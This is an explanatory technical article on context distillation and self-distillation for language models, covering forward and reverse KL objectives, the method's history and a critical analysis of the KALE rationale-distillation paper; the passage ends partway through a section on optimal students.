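# Context distillation and self-distillation: training a language model to answer as if it still had a context it no longer sees

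## What context distillation is and where it comes from

Context distillation is a method of training a language model to answer as if its prompt still contained text that developers have removed. The text may be a set of instructions, a worked solution, written reasoning or feedback on an earlier attempt. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the model answers without the text much as it did with it.

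Context distillation trains a student model to match the predictions of a teacher model that sees extra text the student does not. When the teacher and student are copies of the same model, this is a form of self-distillation. Researchers often call the extra text privileged context or privileged information, because only the teacher has it and only during training.

The original motive for context distillation was efficiency, since a long prompt adds computation to every request and takes up part of the limited text a model can process at once. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, also present it as a way to keep useful knowledge that builds up in a session and would otherwise disappear when the context resets.

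### Next-token distributions and the KL divergence

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a stretch of text, a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. For the Qwen3 models common in recent experiments, that means about 150,000 probabilities at each step, as Robert and Qader (2026) note in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a critical review of self-distillation. The network first computes a raw score for each token, called a logit. A function called the softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities that sum to one:

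p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σᵤ exp(z(u))

To write an answer, software draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The distribution depends on all the text before the next token, so adding text to the prompt shifts the probabilities without changing the weights. Context distillation updates the weights to train the model to produce the shifted probabilities without the added text.

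It needs a measure of how far apart two distributions are, and the usual one is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For distributions P and Q over the same tokens,

KL(P‖Q) = Σᵥ P(v) · log( P(v) / Q(v) )

The sum is zero when the two distributions agree on every token and positive otherwise. In an invented example, the question is whether 91 is prime, and the teacher's prompt also contains the line "91 = 7 × 13".

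| Next token | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| No | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Yes | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Perhaps | 0.05 | 0.10 |

With natural logarithms, the two possible orders give different results:

KL(teacher‖student) = 0.90·ln(0.90/0.50) + 0.05·ln(0.05/0.40) + 0.05·ln(0.05/0.10) ≈ 0.529 − 0.104 − 0.035 = 0.390

KL(student‖teacher) = 0.50·ln(0.50/0.90) + 0.40·ln(0.40/0.05) + 0.10·ln(0.10/0.05) ≈ −0.294 + 0.832 + 0.069 = 0.607

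The first is the forward KL, which weights each token by the teacher's probability, and the second is the reverse KL, which weights it by the student's. The gap between them widens if the teacher's distribution becomes more concentrated. If the teacher puts 0.949 on "No" and only 0.001 on "Yes", the forward KL rises to 0.57. The reverse KL rises to 2.15, because the student still puts 0.40 on "Yes", which now has almost no probability under the teacher. The forward KL instead grows large when the student gives a low probability to a token that has a high probability under the teacher.

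The forward and reverse KL are both zero when the student matches the teacher exactly, so the choice between them would hardly matter if the student could do this, but a student without the context often can't. According to *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023), a student trained with the forward KL has to cover everything the teacher might produce, and may end up giving too much probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. With the reverse KL, it concentrates on the teacher's most likely tokens and its answers become less varied. In the paper's experiments, which used small models learning from a larger one, the better direction depended on the task.

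### The training objective

Most versions of the method share one routine. Draw a question x and a context c, and obtain a response y. If a model samples the response during training, the response is a rollout. Then run both copies over it. At position t both receive the same prefix, meaning the question and the first t − 1 tokens of the response, and the teacher also receives c. Neither copy writes anything at this stage; each only returns its distribution for the next token. Training computes the divergence D between the two distributions at every position, averages over the response, and changes the student's weights so as to lower

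Loss = average over x, c and y of (1/|y|) Σₜ D( teacher(· | c, x, y₁…yₜ₋₁), student(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) )

where |y| is the number of tokens in the response. When D is the forward KL, the effect of one step is easy to read off. As Robert and Qader set out, the derivative of the loss with respect to the student's logit for a token is proportional to the student's probability minus the teacher's. In the example above that is 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35 for "Yes", so training lowers the logit, and 0.50 − 0.90 = −0.40 for "No", so training raises it. Every token in the vocabulary gets a correction of this kind at every position, which is far more information than a single mark for a right or wrong answer.

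Training is on-policy when the student generates the responses it is trained on, and off-policy when they come from another source, such as the teacher, a human author or a stored corpus. This matters because after training, the student has to continue its own partial sentences, including any mistakes in them, and off-policy text may contain few similar passages.

The source of the text also affects what the loss measures. A KL divergence between two distributions over whole responses splits exactly into a sum of token-level divergences if the prefixes are sampled from the distribution that the KL averages over. The reverse KL on the student's rollouts and the forward KL on the teacher's therefore each add up to a divergence between complete answers, apart from the division by length. One of the best-known recent methods instead uses the forward KL on the student's rollouts, which does not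 add up to such a divergence but is also zero when the copies agree at every prefix.

The formula does not specify what the context should contain, whose text to score, which divergence to use, or whether to weight every token equally. It also leaves open whether the teacher's weights stay frozen or follow the student's, and which copy of the model should receive gradients. Published methods differ on all of these points.

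### From privileged information to soft targets

The idea of a teacher with access to more information than the student will have at test time is older than large language models. Vashist and Vapnik (2009), in *A new learning paradigm*, proposed that a teacher should give a learning algorithm explanations, comments and comparisons alongside the usual labelled examples. Gavrilov's slides on that paper, *SVM+* (2012), describe a test in which the algorithm had to tell a handwritten 5 from an 8 in images of ten by ten pixels. An independent expert wrote "poetic" descriptions of the digits, which were turned into 21 numerical features, including two-part-ness, stability and aggressiveness. The algorithm could use these features in training but afterwards had to classify the digits from pixels alone.

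Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, describe a program that must classify biopsy images during surgery, when there is no time to consult a pathologist, but that can be trained using pathologists' written reports on past images. They also suggest why such reports might help. For the classifiers they study, the bound on error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, if some rule in the permitted set separates the classes perfectly, and only in proportion to 1/√n if none does. By their estimate, this can be the difference between needing 320 training examples and needing 100,000. A teacher who could state how badly the best rule misses each example would restore the faster rate. Real teachers cannot supply these numbers, and Vapnik and Izmailov call it a "guess" that a good explanation can partly replace them.

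Distillation was originally a way to replace a large model with a smaller one that is less expensive to run. Building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained a small network to reproduce the output probabilities of a large network, or the averaged probabilities of several networks. They called these probabilities soft targets, in contrast to hard targets, which give only the right answer. Soft targets also carry information in the probabilities of the wrong answers. For example, a picture of a BMW is much more likely to be mistaken for a garbage truck than for a carrot, though both chances are small. To bring out such small differences, Hinton and colleagues flattened the distribution by dividing the logits by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax.

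"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports a test on handwritten digits in which a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft targets. In another experiment, every 3 was removed from the data used for the transfer. After a correction to the bias term for the missing class, the smaller network still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned about 3s from the probabilities that the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

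Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015) combined the two lines of work in *Unifying distillation and privileged information*. They train a teacher on the privileged descriptions, record its soft predictions, and train a student on the ordinary inputs to match a mixture of those predictions and the true labels. This is Hinton's distillation when the privileged description is the same as the ordinary input and the student is the smaller model, and learning with privileged information when the description contains something extra. Their explanation of why the student should benefit relies on assumptions about how fast the teacher and student learn, so it explains when the method could help but doesn't show that it does. The method also requires training a separate teacher for each kind of privileged description. This step is unnecessary with a language model, which can use a new text as soon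 as it is in the prompt.

### The first context distillation, 2021

The term "context distillation" comes from Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, an early paper from the AI company Anthropic. They wanted an assistant that was "helpful, honest, and harmless", and the simplest way they found to get one was a long prompt of fourteen invented conversations, about 4,600 words, in which the assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers wrote the prompt without much tuning. None of the conversations shows the assistant refusing a harmful request. The models had between 13 million and 52 billion parameters and were trained only to predict text, without the conversational training that present-day assistants get. Without a prompt, they would hardly have kept to a dialogue format.

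The prompt took up much of the models' window of 8,192 tokens. An obvious remedy was to fine-tune the model on the prompt itself, that is, to continue training on that text. Askell and colleagues show with a toy example why this has a different effect. Put the numbers from 1 to 63 in a model's prompt, and it predicts 64 next. Fine-tune it on the same list, and it learns that texts like this list are common; it will pick up the counting once a sequence is under way, but it does not begin at 64. A prompt asks what follows given the context, whereas fine-tuning changes what the model expects text in general to look like. Their loss therefore compares the original model with the context C to the new model without it, on text X from a large corpus:

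L(θ) = KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

This is a forward KL on off-policy text. Half of the passages they used were generic pretraining data, and half were questions and answers from Stack Exchange, with a label before each answer to mark it as the assistant's turn. They placed the prompt before each passage and ran the 52-billion-parameter model on the combined text. Each sequence had room for about 1,500 tokens after the prompt. For each token, they stored the 50 highest log-probabilities and grouped the remaining probability into a 51st category. The student therefore learned the total probability the teacher gave to the other 65,486 tokens in the vocabulary, but not how the teacher divided it among them.

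They then trained models of every size on these stored predictions. Only the largest model was trained to match a prompted copy of itself, so the smaller ones were also learning from a bigger model.

The distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones on many, but not all, of the tests. To measure toxicity, the researchers had the models continue 1,000 sentence openings, half of them already toxic, and scored the results with an automatic detector, though they caution that such detectors have known biases. Prompting and distillation both lowered the toxicity scores, by similar amounts in the larger models. Distillation slightly improved the largest models' results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. Both methods slightly reduced accuracy on Lambada, a word-prediction test.

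Distillation did better than fine-tuning on the prompt, but most of its lead disappeared when the researchers gave the models a short prompt after training.

In head-to-head comparisons, contractors who talked to the models preferred the distilled version to the fully prompted one 46% of the time, at both 13 and 52 billion parameters. Askell and colleagues call this weak evidence of a small loss. The same contractors preferred the prompted 13-billion model to the prompted 52-billion one 45% of the time, so by their judgement distilling the prompt lowered quality nearly as much as using a model a quarter of the size. The researchers attributed the narrow gap between sizes to the raters' brief instructions and incentive to hurry. If they were right, the test could also have understated the loss from distillation.

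Other groups developed the same idea independently. One called it "prompt injection", a term that now usually means an attack on a model. *Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) recounts this and treats the method as a general way of learning, from step-by-step reasoning as well as from fixed prompts. Research on the version with on-policy rollouts and privileged information has since grown quickly, and Robert and Qader count more than two hundred works up to August 2026.

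### How it differs from neighbouring methods

In ordinary distillation, the teacher is a stronger model than the student, and both read the same input. Snell and colleagues say that a difference in weights drives learning in ordinary distillation, whereas in context distillation the two copies start with identical weights and differ in what they read and have to predict. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026), a paper on models that act over many turns, calls ordinary distillation "information-symmetric" and context distillation "information-asymmetric". The two can be combined, as they were for Anthropic's smaller students. The term "self-distillation" doesn't always refer to context distillation, since, as *Search-E1* (2026) points out, it also covers a model that learns from its own earlier version with no extra context.

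Fine-tuning on hard labels is more closely related to context distillation. A developer has the teacher write an answer with the context in view, then trains the student to produce exactly those tokens. Averaged over many samples, this has the same objective as minimizing the forward KL on the teacher's text, but each sample carries much less information. In the prime number example, a draw would typically give the student "No" and no information about the other tokens, while one draw in twenty would give it "Yes". Snell and colleagues avoided hard labels because these discard the information in the logits and make the gradients noisy. Full distributions took too much memory, so the team approximated each one with 100 sampled tokens.

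A prompt can also be compressed into a few special tokens. The model's weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only a soft prefix, a short series of vectors placed before each input as if they were tokens. The loss can be the same as in the usual form of context distillation. *Correcting or Continuing* (2026), for example, applies the token-level KL to students of this kind. But a soft prefix must accompany every later request and takes up a little of the context window each time, whereas the usual form changes the model's weights and needs nothing added to the prompt.

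## Distilling a written rationale, step by step

A rationale is written reasoning that leads from a question to its answer. Developers can use one as a training target, so the model learns to write out the reasoning before it answers. They can also put it in the teacher's context, as context distillation does. The student then learns only from the rationale's effect on the teacher's predictions and never has to produce the rationale itself.

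Accuracy often rises when the teacher's context contains a rationale. It is harder to tell whether the student has learned any of the reasoning, because a rationale usually also reveals the answer.

### Learning to add without the working

Snell and colleagues tested the idea in 2022 on sums of up to eight digits, calling the written working a scratchpad. The developer supplies a source of questions, a prompt for the teacher, a shorter prompt for the student, and a rule that extracts the final answer from the teacher's output. The teacher, whose weights stay fixed, reads a sum and writes a scratchpad followed by the answer. The rule discards the scratchpad, and the student, which sees only the sum, learns to predict the answer immediately.

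The researchers made a teacher by fine-tuning T5-small, a small language model, on 500 sums with worked solutions. The teacher was 93% accurate when it wrote out its working. The student, which had to answer directly, scored 0% before distillation and 94.7% afterwards on 10,000 new sums, using about an eighth as many tokens as the teacher.

The team also trained two models with the same 500 solutions as targets. One learned first to write scratchpads and then to answer directly, and it reached 72%. The other learned both tasks together and reached 61%. But this comparison favours distillation, because the teacher could label many new practice sums, while these two models were trained on the same 500 a thousand times.

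During distillation, the student saw only addition problems and the teacher's predictions for each digit of the answer, not the scratchpad. Because the teacher had already written out its working, those predictions probably left little doubt about any digit, so a calculator could have produced nearly the same training data with fewer mistakes. Snell and colleagues did not train a control model on equally many problems with correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether the teacher's reasoning contributed anything except the labels. It does show that a model can learn to answer quickly from data it produced with its own slow, written reasoning.

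They then tested whether the new skill would carry over to other tasks, using an 11-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned on more than 1,600 kinds of language task. The teacher copy got 97% of sums right with a scratchpad. Distillation raised the student's accuracy on eight-digit addition without a scratchpad from 1% to only 17%, so most of the teacher's ability did not transfer at this scale. On simple word problems, such as how many turkeys two people have between them, accuracy rose from 17% to 30%. The student's score on general instructions stayed about the same, probably because the researchers mixed 65,536 ordinary instruction examples into the 10,000 from distillation. They concluded that the ability to add had transferred to related tasks, but the transfer is narrow, since each word problem is itself a sum of two numbers.

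### Distilling examples and explanations

The same paper includes a test on SPIDER, a dataset for translating English questions about databases into the query language SQL. Here the extra context was a set of solved examples without reasoning. The researchers compared distilling the examples with fine-tuning on them directly.

| Exact-match accuracy (%) | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, examples in the prompt | 27.7 | 28.2 |
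| Student before distillation | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Student after distillation | 22.1 | 27.9 |
| Fine-tuning on the examples | 13.4 | 18.9 |

With eight examples, the student nearly matched the teacher. The researchers reported the fine-tuning baseline at its best epoch, which helps it. But distillation again had extra material, because the model had invented new questions for the teacher to answer. In another run, they distilled eight examples, although only four fit in the context window, by giving the teacher a different random four each time. This raised accuracy from 14.2% to 16.2%.

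Written explanations are closer to rationales. For ten language tasks, Snell and colleagues gave the teacher explanations of why certain sample answers were right or wrong. The more these explanations improved the teacher's score on a task, the more the student gained from distillation (r = 0.75). This suggests that the student learns what the context contributes, but ten tasks are few, and the team chose five of them because explanations helped the teacher most on those tasks.

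Another experiment from the paper shows that a student can match its teacher by relying on the wrong cue, since the loss depends only on how closely their outputs match. The researchers trained a student to perform one of four tasks according to an index number in its prompt, while the teacher saw the full instructions. In one version, each index appeared only with inputs from its own task. The student then scored 68% with the right index but still 61% with a wrong one, so it was mostly ignoring the number and recognising the task from the input. When the researchers mixed the inputs across all four indices, accuracy with a wrong index fell to 16%.

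### Recent versions of the scratchpad experiment

In *General Decision Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply the same approach to current models that write long reasoning before they answer. They let the model reason about a multiple-choice or true-or-false question, record its resulting probabilities for the options, and train it to give those probabilities in its first answer token. They use no labelled answers or stronger teacher.

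On a benchmark of 10,938 questions, the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B scored 73.8% when it answered immediately and 79.5% when it reasoned first. After distillation it scored 79.2% without writing any reasoning. Distillation raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 61.4% to 71.9%, slightly above the 70.7% it had reached with reasoning. It also reduced the average gap between the larger model's stated confidence and its accuracy from 17 percentage points to 1.5. The gap was 10 points when that model reasoned in writing.

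These students gained most of the benefit of reasoning on questions with a fixed set of options, and their teacher had no access to the correct answers. Other work shortens the reasoning instead of removing it. In *Masked Self-Distillation* (2026), two Qwen3 models learned to solve mathematics and graph-colouring problems with shorter reasoning and better results. Ordinary fine-tuning also shortened the reasoning but made the models generalise less well. In *Learning through Internalization* (2026), which removed reasoning steps gradually, accuracy outside the training distribution also fell as a model dropped more steps.

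### KALE: rationales from a knowledge graph

*KALE* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, January 2026), short for "Knowledge-Aware Learning", applied context distillation to questions that depend on facts. It addresses cases where a language model has stored a fact but fails to use it. In *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2025), for example, models were good at retrieving a person's attribute but struggled with simple questions about it, such as whether a number was even or odd. Lv and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on questions and answers doesn't fix this problem, but that training with rationales can.

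The rationales come from Wikidata, a large public knowledge graph in which facts are links between entities. For each training question, software first identifies the entities in the question and in the correct answer. It then searches for chains of links from one to the other, up to three links long. An exhaustive search took over a week for one benchmark's training set, so the researchers used A*, a search algorithm that explores the most promising entities first. For each entity e, it computes

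f(e) = g(e) + h(e)

where g(e) is the number of links already followed and h(e) is an estimate of how many remain. The estimate uses ten "anchor" entities near the answer. If an anchor is three links from the answer and one link from e, then e must be at least two links from the answer, since otherwise there would be a shorter route from the anchor. The algorithm takes the largest such bound over all anchors. It therefore never overestimates the distance, and the search finished in under four hours.

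Finally, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, receives the question, the correct answer and the chains, and writes an explanation that refers to the chains. Its instructions allow it to rely on its own knowledge if the chains look irrelevant. The correct answer is therefore used at every stage, since it sets the end point of the search and is also in GPT-4o's prompt. On the benchmark for which Lv and colleagues give figures, about 98% of the chains reach that end point.

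### The loss, and the colour of the Sun

The student p sees the instruction and the question. The teacher q also sees the rationale. Training minimises

L(θ) = average of KL( p_θ(· | question, output so far) ‖ q(· | question, rationale, output so far) )

and changes only the student, while the teacher is a frozen checkpoint. Because the student's distribution comes first, this is the reverse KL. Both copies read a reference output token by token, a practice known as teacher forcing, so the training is off-policy and the token-level terms do not add up to a divergence between complete answers.

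The formula above follows the paper's notation section, where the two prompts differ only in the rationale. In the training section, however, the input to both copies is given as the instruction, question and answer. If that were correct, the student would see the answer in its prompt during training and would have little need to learn how to find it. This is probably a slip, since the surrounding text describes the student's input as just the instruction and the question, but the interpretation of the results depends on whether the student saw the answer.

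The paper's running example is the question "What is the true color of the Sun?", with the options red, yellow, white and blue. The search links the Sun to full-spectrum light, and full-spectrum light to white light. GPT-4o turns this chain into two sentences, which say that the Sun's light contains the whole visible spectrum and that these colours combine to make white light. Suppose the two copies then predict the answer as follows (the numbers are invented).

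| Next token | Teacher, with rationale | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Yellow | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| White | 0.96 | 0.30 |
| Blue | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The reverse KL is

0.05·ln(0.05/0.01) + 0.60·ln(0.60/0.02) + 0.30·ln(0.30/0.96) + 0.05·ln(0.05/0.01) ≈ 0.08 + 2.04 − 0.35 + 0.08 = 1.85

Almost all of it comes from "Yellow". The derivative of the reverse KL with respect to the student's logit for a token v is

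p(v) · ( ln( p(v)/q(v) ) − KL )

This is about 0.93 for "Yellow" and −0.90 for "White", so a training step lowers the first logit and raises the second.

Now suppose the teacher's context had contained only the sentence "The answer is white." The teacher would probably have given much the same four probabilities, so the student would have received much the same update. At the position of the answer, the teacher affects the loss only through these probabilities, which don't show whether its context contained an explanation or just the answer.

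The rationale could have more influence if the reference output also includes an explanation, because the rationale would then make words such as "spectrum" more likely, and the student would learn to produce them. Lv and colleagues do not specify what the reference output contains, but at test time they instruct every model to explain before answering. Unlike the student in the addition experiment, a KALE model therefore still writes out its reasoning, and it takes about as long as a model without KALE training (7.50 seconds per question for Llama 3 8B, against 7.44). It may have internalised the help that the rationale gave, rather than the reasoning itself.

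### What the ablations show

Lv and colleagues tested KALE on eight benchmarks with six models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. With the three models they feature, KALE beat all thirteen main baselines on every benchmark. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on ARC-e, a set of grade-school science questions, most with four answer options.

| Training | Accuracy on ARC-e (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 69.90 |
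| Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers | 71.74 |
| Cross-entropy on the rationale data | 78.70 |
| KALE with rationales that Llama 3 8B wrote itself | 80.08 |
| KALE with rationales written without the graph | 81.65 |
| KALE | 86.45 |
| KALE with irrelevant rationales | 66.20 |
| KALE with contrastive rationales | 63.56 |

The test set has 2,376 questions, so the standard error from the choice of questions is below one percentage point. The paper reports only one figure per setting, so it doesn't show how much the results vary between training runs.

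The paper's evidence for using a rationale as context is the gap between 78.70 for cross-entropy training and 86.45 for KALE. In the cross-entropy run, the rationale was part of the training data and the model learned from hard targets. KALE moves the rationale into the teacher's prompt and also switches to soft targets, so the comparison cannot separate the two changes. Two related baselines also scored below KALE in the same test. The method in *Knowledge Graph Finetuning Enhances Knowledge Manipulation in Large Language Models* (Chen et al., 2025), which adds generated explanations to the fine-tuning data, scored 79.55. A method that distils GPT-4o's chains of thought into the student scored 82.92. The gap between KALE and cross-entropy training is larger with Mistral 7B. Cross-entropy on the rationale data reduced its accuracy on ARC-e from 68.31 to 63.05, while KALE raised it to 77.95.

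Llama 3 8B still improved by ten points when it wrote its own training rationales, so the gain does not depend entirely on GPT-4o. The graph also helps, but Llama 3 8B kept about 70% of KALE's gain over the untrained model when the rationale writer had only the question and the answer.

The last two rows come from an experiment meant to show that the rationale's content matters. When GPT-4o wrote rationales that were irrelevant to the chains or contradicted them, accuracy fell below that of the untrained model, so not just any extra text helps. But we would expect the same result if a rationale only passed on the answer, because an irrelevant rationale doesn't reveal the answer and a contradictory one may point to a wrong option.

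### Reasoning or just the answer?

Lv and colleagues write that minimising the divergence forces the model to "internalize" the information in the rationale, which includes the answer. All six sample rationales in the paper name the correct option or something very close to it, such as "white light" for "white". When the researchers had GPT-5 grade the rationales for one benchmark, it rated 100% of them complete.

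An answer-matched control would test this directly. The simplest version would give the teacher the correct option as context, with no explanation, and keep everything else the same. If the student still reached 86%, the explanation would have added nothing. Lv and colleagues did not run such a control. Supervised fine-tuning does use the answer alone, but as a hard target, so it differs from KALE in the same ways as the cross-entropy run does.

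Some of the results are still hard to explain if only the answer matters. Supervised fine-tuning on the same answers gained less than two points on ARC-e. A mismatch between the training text and the model's own writing doesn't seem to explain this small gain, since a baseline fine-tuned on text the model itself had generated scored just 71.44. With Mistral 7B, rationales written without the graph lowered accuracy on ARC-e to 65.45, below the untrained model, even though their writer had seen the answer. The same kind of rationale helped Mistral on the other seven benchmarks. Together, these comparisons make it plausible that good explanations contribute something beyond the answer, but they don't show how much, because no pair of runs differs only in the explanation.

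### The "known but incorrect" analysis

Lv and colleagues also tried to measure more directly whether KALE helps a model use facts it already has. For each question in AbsR, a reasoning benchmark largely written by GPT-4, they showed the model a statement of the relevant fact and asked whether the statement was correct. They counted the fact as known if the model answered yes, then checked whether the model answered the benchmark question correctly.

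For Llama 3 8B, 34.95% of questions were known and answered correctly after supervised fine-tuning, and 28.43% were known but answered incorrectly. After KALE, the figures were 82.94% and 4.15%. The share of wrong answers among known questions fell from about 45% to 5%.

This supports their account less than it seems to, because the measure is weak. A model that answers yes to every statement would count as knowing every fact, and the paper's examples contain only true statements. Some of these statements also nearly give away the answer. For example, the statement that bananas grow upward against gravity is paired with the question of which way bananas grow.

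The share of known facts also differs between the two models, at about 63% after supervised fine-tuning and 87% after KALE. If KALE only helped the model use what it already knew, there would be no obvious reason for this share to differ so much. KALE may have taught the model new facts, or made it more likely to answer yes.

The figures for other methods also have a problem. Questions classed as known but incorrect cannot count towards accuracy. Yet for six of the baselines with Llama 3 8B, the known and correct share and the known but incorrect share add up exactly to the method's overall accuracy on AbsR, which the definitions do not explain. For self-distillation fine-tuning, which trains on the model's own text, the shares are 56.28 and 19.87, and the accuracy is 76.15. The second figure may actually be the share of questions the model got right without knowing the fact. Until someone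 resolves this, the comparison between KALE and these baselines is not reliable evidence about unused knowledge.

### Training and testing on the same benchmarks

Lv and colleagues trained each model in the main results for three epochs on one benchmark's training set, then tested it on the same benchmark's test questions. They followed this protocol to match earlier work, but it means the results on the eight benchmarks don't show whether what a model learned carries over to another kind of question.

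In a further run, called joint training, a single Llama 3 8B model trained on all eight training sets merged. The paper presents this run as evidence of generalisation across tasks. Compared with separate training, scores improved on the three logical-reasoning benchmarks and declined on reading comprehension, for example from 68.61 to 64.41 on questions from high-school English exams. This shows that one model can learn from all the sets at once. But every test had a matching training set, so the run does not measure performance on a benchmark that the model had not trained on.

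The test questions were new, so the models can't have succeeded just by memorising answers. KALE also needed little data. With 5% of the AbsR training set, it raised Llama 3 8B from 62.68 to 74.88, while supervised fine-tuning on the same share reached 63.98. Such a gain might come from better reasoning, but it might also come from learning regularities of the benchmark, such as how its correct options tend to read. AbsR could be prone to this because GPT-4 wrote both the training and test questions.

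The paper does include one test without a matching training set. On MT-Bench, a collection of open-ended requests, GPT-5 preferred the KALE version of Llama 3 8B to the untrained one in 82.5% of comparisons and the untrained one in 6.25%. The training evidently did not damage the model's general writing, and may have improved it. But the judge compared whole replies, so its preferences don't measure factual reasoning. A more direct test would be to train a model with KALE on some of the eight benchmarks and test it on the rest, but Lv and colleagues report no such experiment.

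## What a perfect fit would transfer

Training seldom brings a student to the lowest loss it could reach, but a student at that minimum would show the most that context distillation could transfer. That limit depends mostly on whether the student can tell, from the text it receives, which context the teacher has.

### One context for every question

Askell and colleagues put the same fourteen conversations before every passage. When the context is fixed, the teacher's next-token probabilities depend only on the question and the prefix, both of which the student receives. A student with enough capacity can therefore match the teacher at every position, and the loss can fall to zero. This also holds when the student's prompt identifies the context, as the index number did in Snell and colleagues' experiment with four tasks.

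When the student nearly matches the teacher, the direction of the KL divergence matters little because the forward and reverse KL have nearly the same gradient, as *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) explains. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.90, the student gives it 0.89, and only one other token is possible, the forward KL is 0.00052 and the reverse KL is 0.00054.

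### Contexts that vary

Most recent methods give the teacher a context written for the particular question, such as a worked solution. A problem may have several correct solutions, and the student isn't shown the teacher's, so it has to make the same prediction whichever one the teacher was given.

Write H for what the student sees at a given position, meaning the question and the prefix. Let q_c be the teacher's distribution for the next token when the context is c, and let p be the student's. The average teacher is

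q̄(v) = average of q_c(v) over the contexts c that could accompany H

where each context counts in proportion to its probability given H. To see what the forward KL does, put q̄ into the logarithm:

log( q_c(v) / p(v) ) = log( q_c(v) / q̄(v) ) + log( q̄(v) / p(v) )

Now weight each term by q_c(v), add up over tokens and average over contexts. The ratio q̄(v)/p(v) does not involve c, so in that term the averaging turns the weight q_c(v) into q̄(v). The result is

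average of KL(q_c‖p) = KL(q̄‖p) + average of KL(q_c‖q̄)

The student can reduce KL(q̄‖p) to zero by matching the average teacher. The average of KL(q_c‖q̄) is the mutual information between the next token and the context, given H. It measures how much knowing the context would improve predictions of the teacher's next token. This average does not depend on the student's distribution p, so no student can reduce it at that prefix.

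Feng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *PAST*, describe this as a projection of many teachers onto one. They show that the average teacher is still the target when the student is too small to represent it exactly, and that the student then gets as close as it can. They also point out that the gap between teacher and student before training is the sum of the same two parts. A large gap may therefore contain very little that the student can learn.

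Suppose the teacher's context is equally likely to be a full solution or a vague hint, and only two tokens are possible.

| | Probability of A | Probability of B | Loss left over (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher with the solution | 0.99 | 0.01 | |
| Teacher with the hint | 0.50 | 0.50 | |
| Best student, forward KL | 0.745 | 0.255 | 0.193 |
| Best student, reverse KL | 0.909 | 0.091 | 0.256 |

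Under the forward KL, the best student gives A the average of the two teachers' probabilities, (0.99 + 0.50)/2 = 0.745. The divergence is then 0.249 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms) for the teacher with the solution and 0.137 nats for the teacher with the hint, an average of 0.193 nats.

This student is also less certain than its teachers are on average. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) proves that the average teacher's entropy, which measures how spread out its probabilities are, is never below the average entropy of the individual teachers. In the example, the average teacher's entropy is 0.568 nats, while the individual teachers' entropies average 0.375.

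### The optimum under reverse KL

For the reverse KL, the quantity to minimise is

average of KL(p‖q_c) = Σᵥ p(v) · ( log p(v) − average of log q_c(v) )

Here the teachers enter through the average of their logarithms, which corresponds to a geometric mean. Define

g(v) = exp( average of log q_c(v) ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes g sum to one over all tokens. Then the average of log q_c(v) equals log g(v) + log Z, and substituting it gives

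average of KL(p‖q_c) = KL(p‖g) − log Z

The best student is therefore g, the normalised geometric mean of the teachers. A geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary mean, so Z is at most one and the leftover −log Z is never negative. It is zero only if all contexts lead to the same predictions. *Flux-OPD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives this proof and uses −log Z to measure how much the predictions differ between contexts. Where −log Z is large, the method keeps the target closer to the predictions of a teacher without context.

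In the example, the geometric mean is √(0.99 × 0.50) = 0.704 for A and √(0.01 × 0.50) = 0.071 for B. These sum to Z = 0.774, so the student gives A a probability of 0.704/0.774 = 0.909, and the remaining loss is −ln 0.774 = 0.256 nats. The student's entropy is 0.306 nats, so it is now more certain than its teachers are on average.

*Learning from Own Solutions* (2026) points out that the ordinary average is large for a token if any teacher gives it a high probability, while the geometric mean is large only if no teacher gives it a probability near zero. If the teacher with the solution lowers B's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001, the forward-KL student's probability for A rises only from 0.745 to 0.750, while the reverse-KL student's rises from 0.909 to 0.990.

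This helps when the teacher that rules out a token is right, and does damage when it is wrong. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li et al., 2026) studies students that learn from several teachers, which is mathematically the same problem. In one of its examples, an expert with 90% of the weight gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99. Under the forward KL, the other teacher cannot push the student's probability for that answer below 0.9 × 0.99 ≈ 0.89. Under the reverse KL, it can push that probability arbitrarily low. With these weights, the other teacher must give the correct answer a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸ before the student's drops below one half. That would be extreme for a single token, but over a long answer, small differences at each token can multiply to ratios of this size.

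### How the scored text changes the optimum

The average over contexts uses their probabilities given H, and H includes the prefix. These probabilities depend on who wrote the prefix.

A prefix written by the teacher is evidence about which context the teacher had. Suppose the teacher would write the prefix with probability 0.08 when it has the solution and 0.02 when it has the hint. After that prefix, the solution is four times as likely as the hint. The best student under the forward KL then gives A a probability of 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.892 instead of 0.745. Di and colleagues show that these weights are the posterior probabilities from Bayes' rule.

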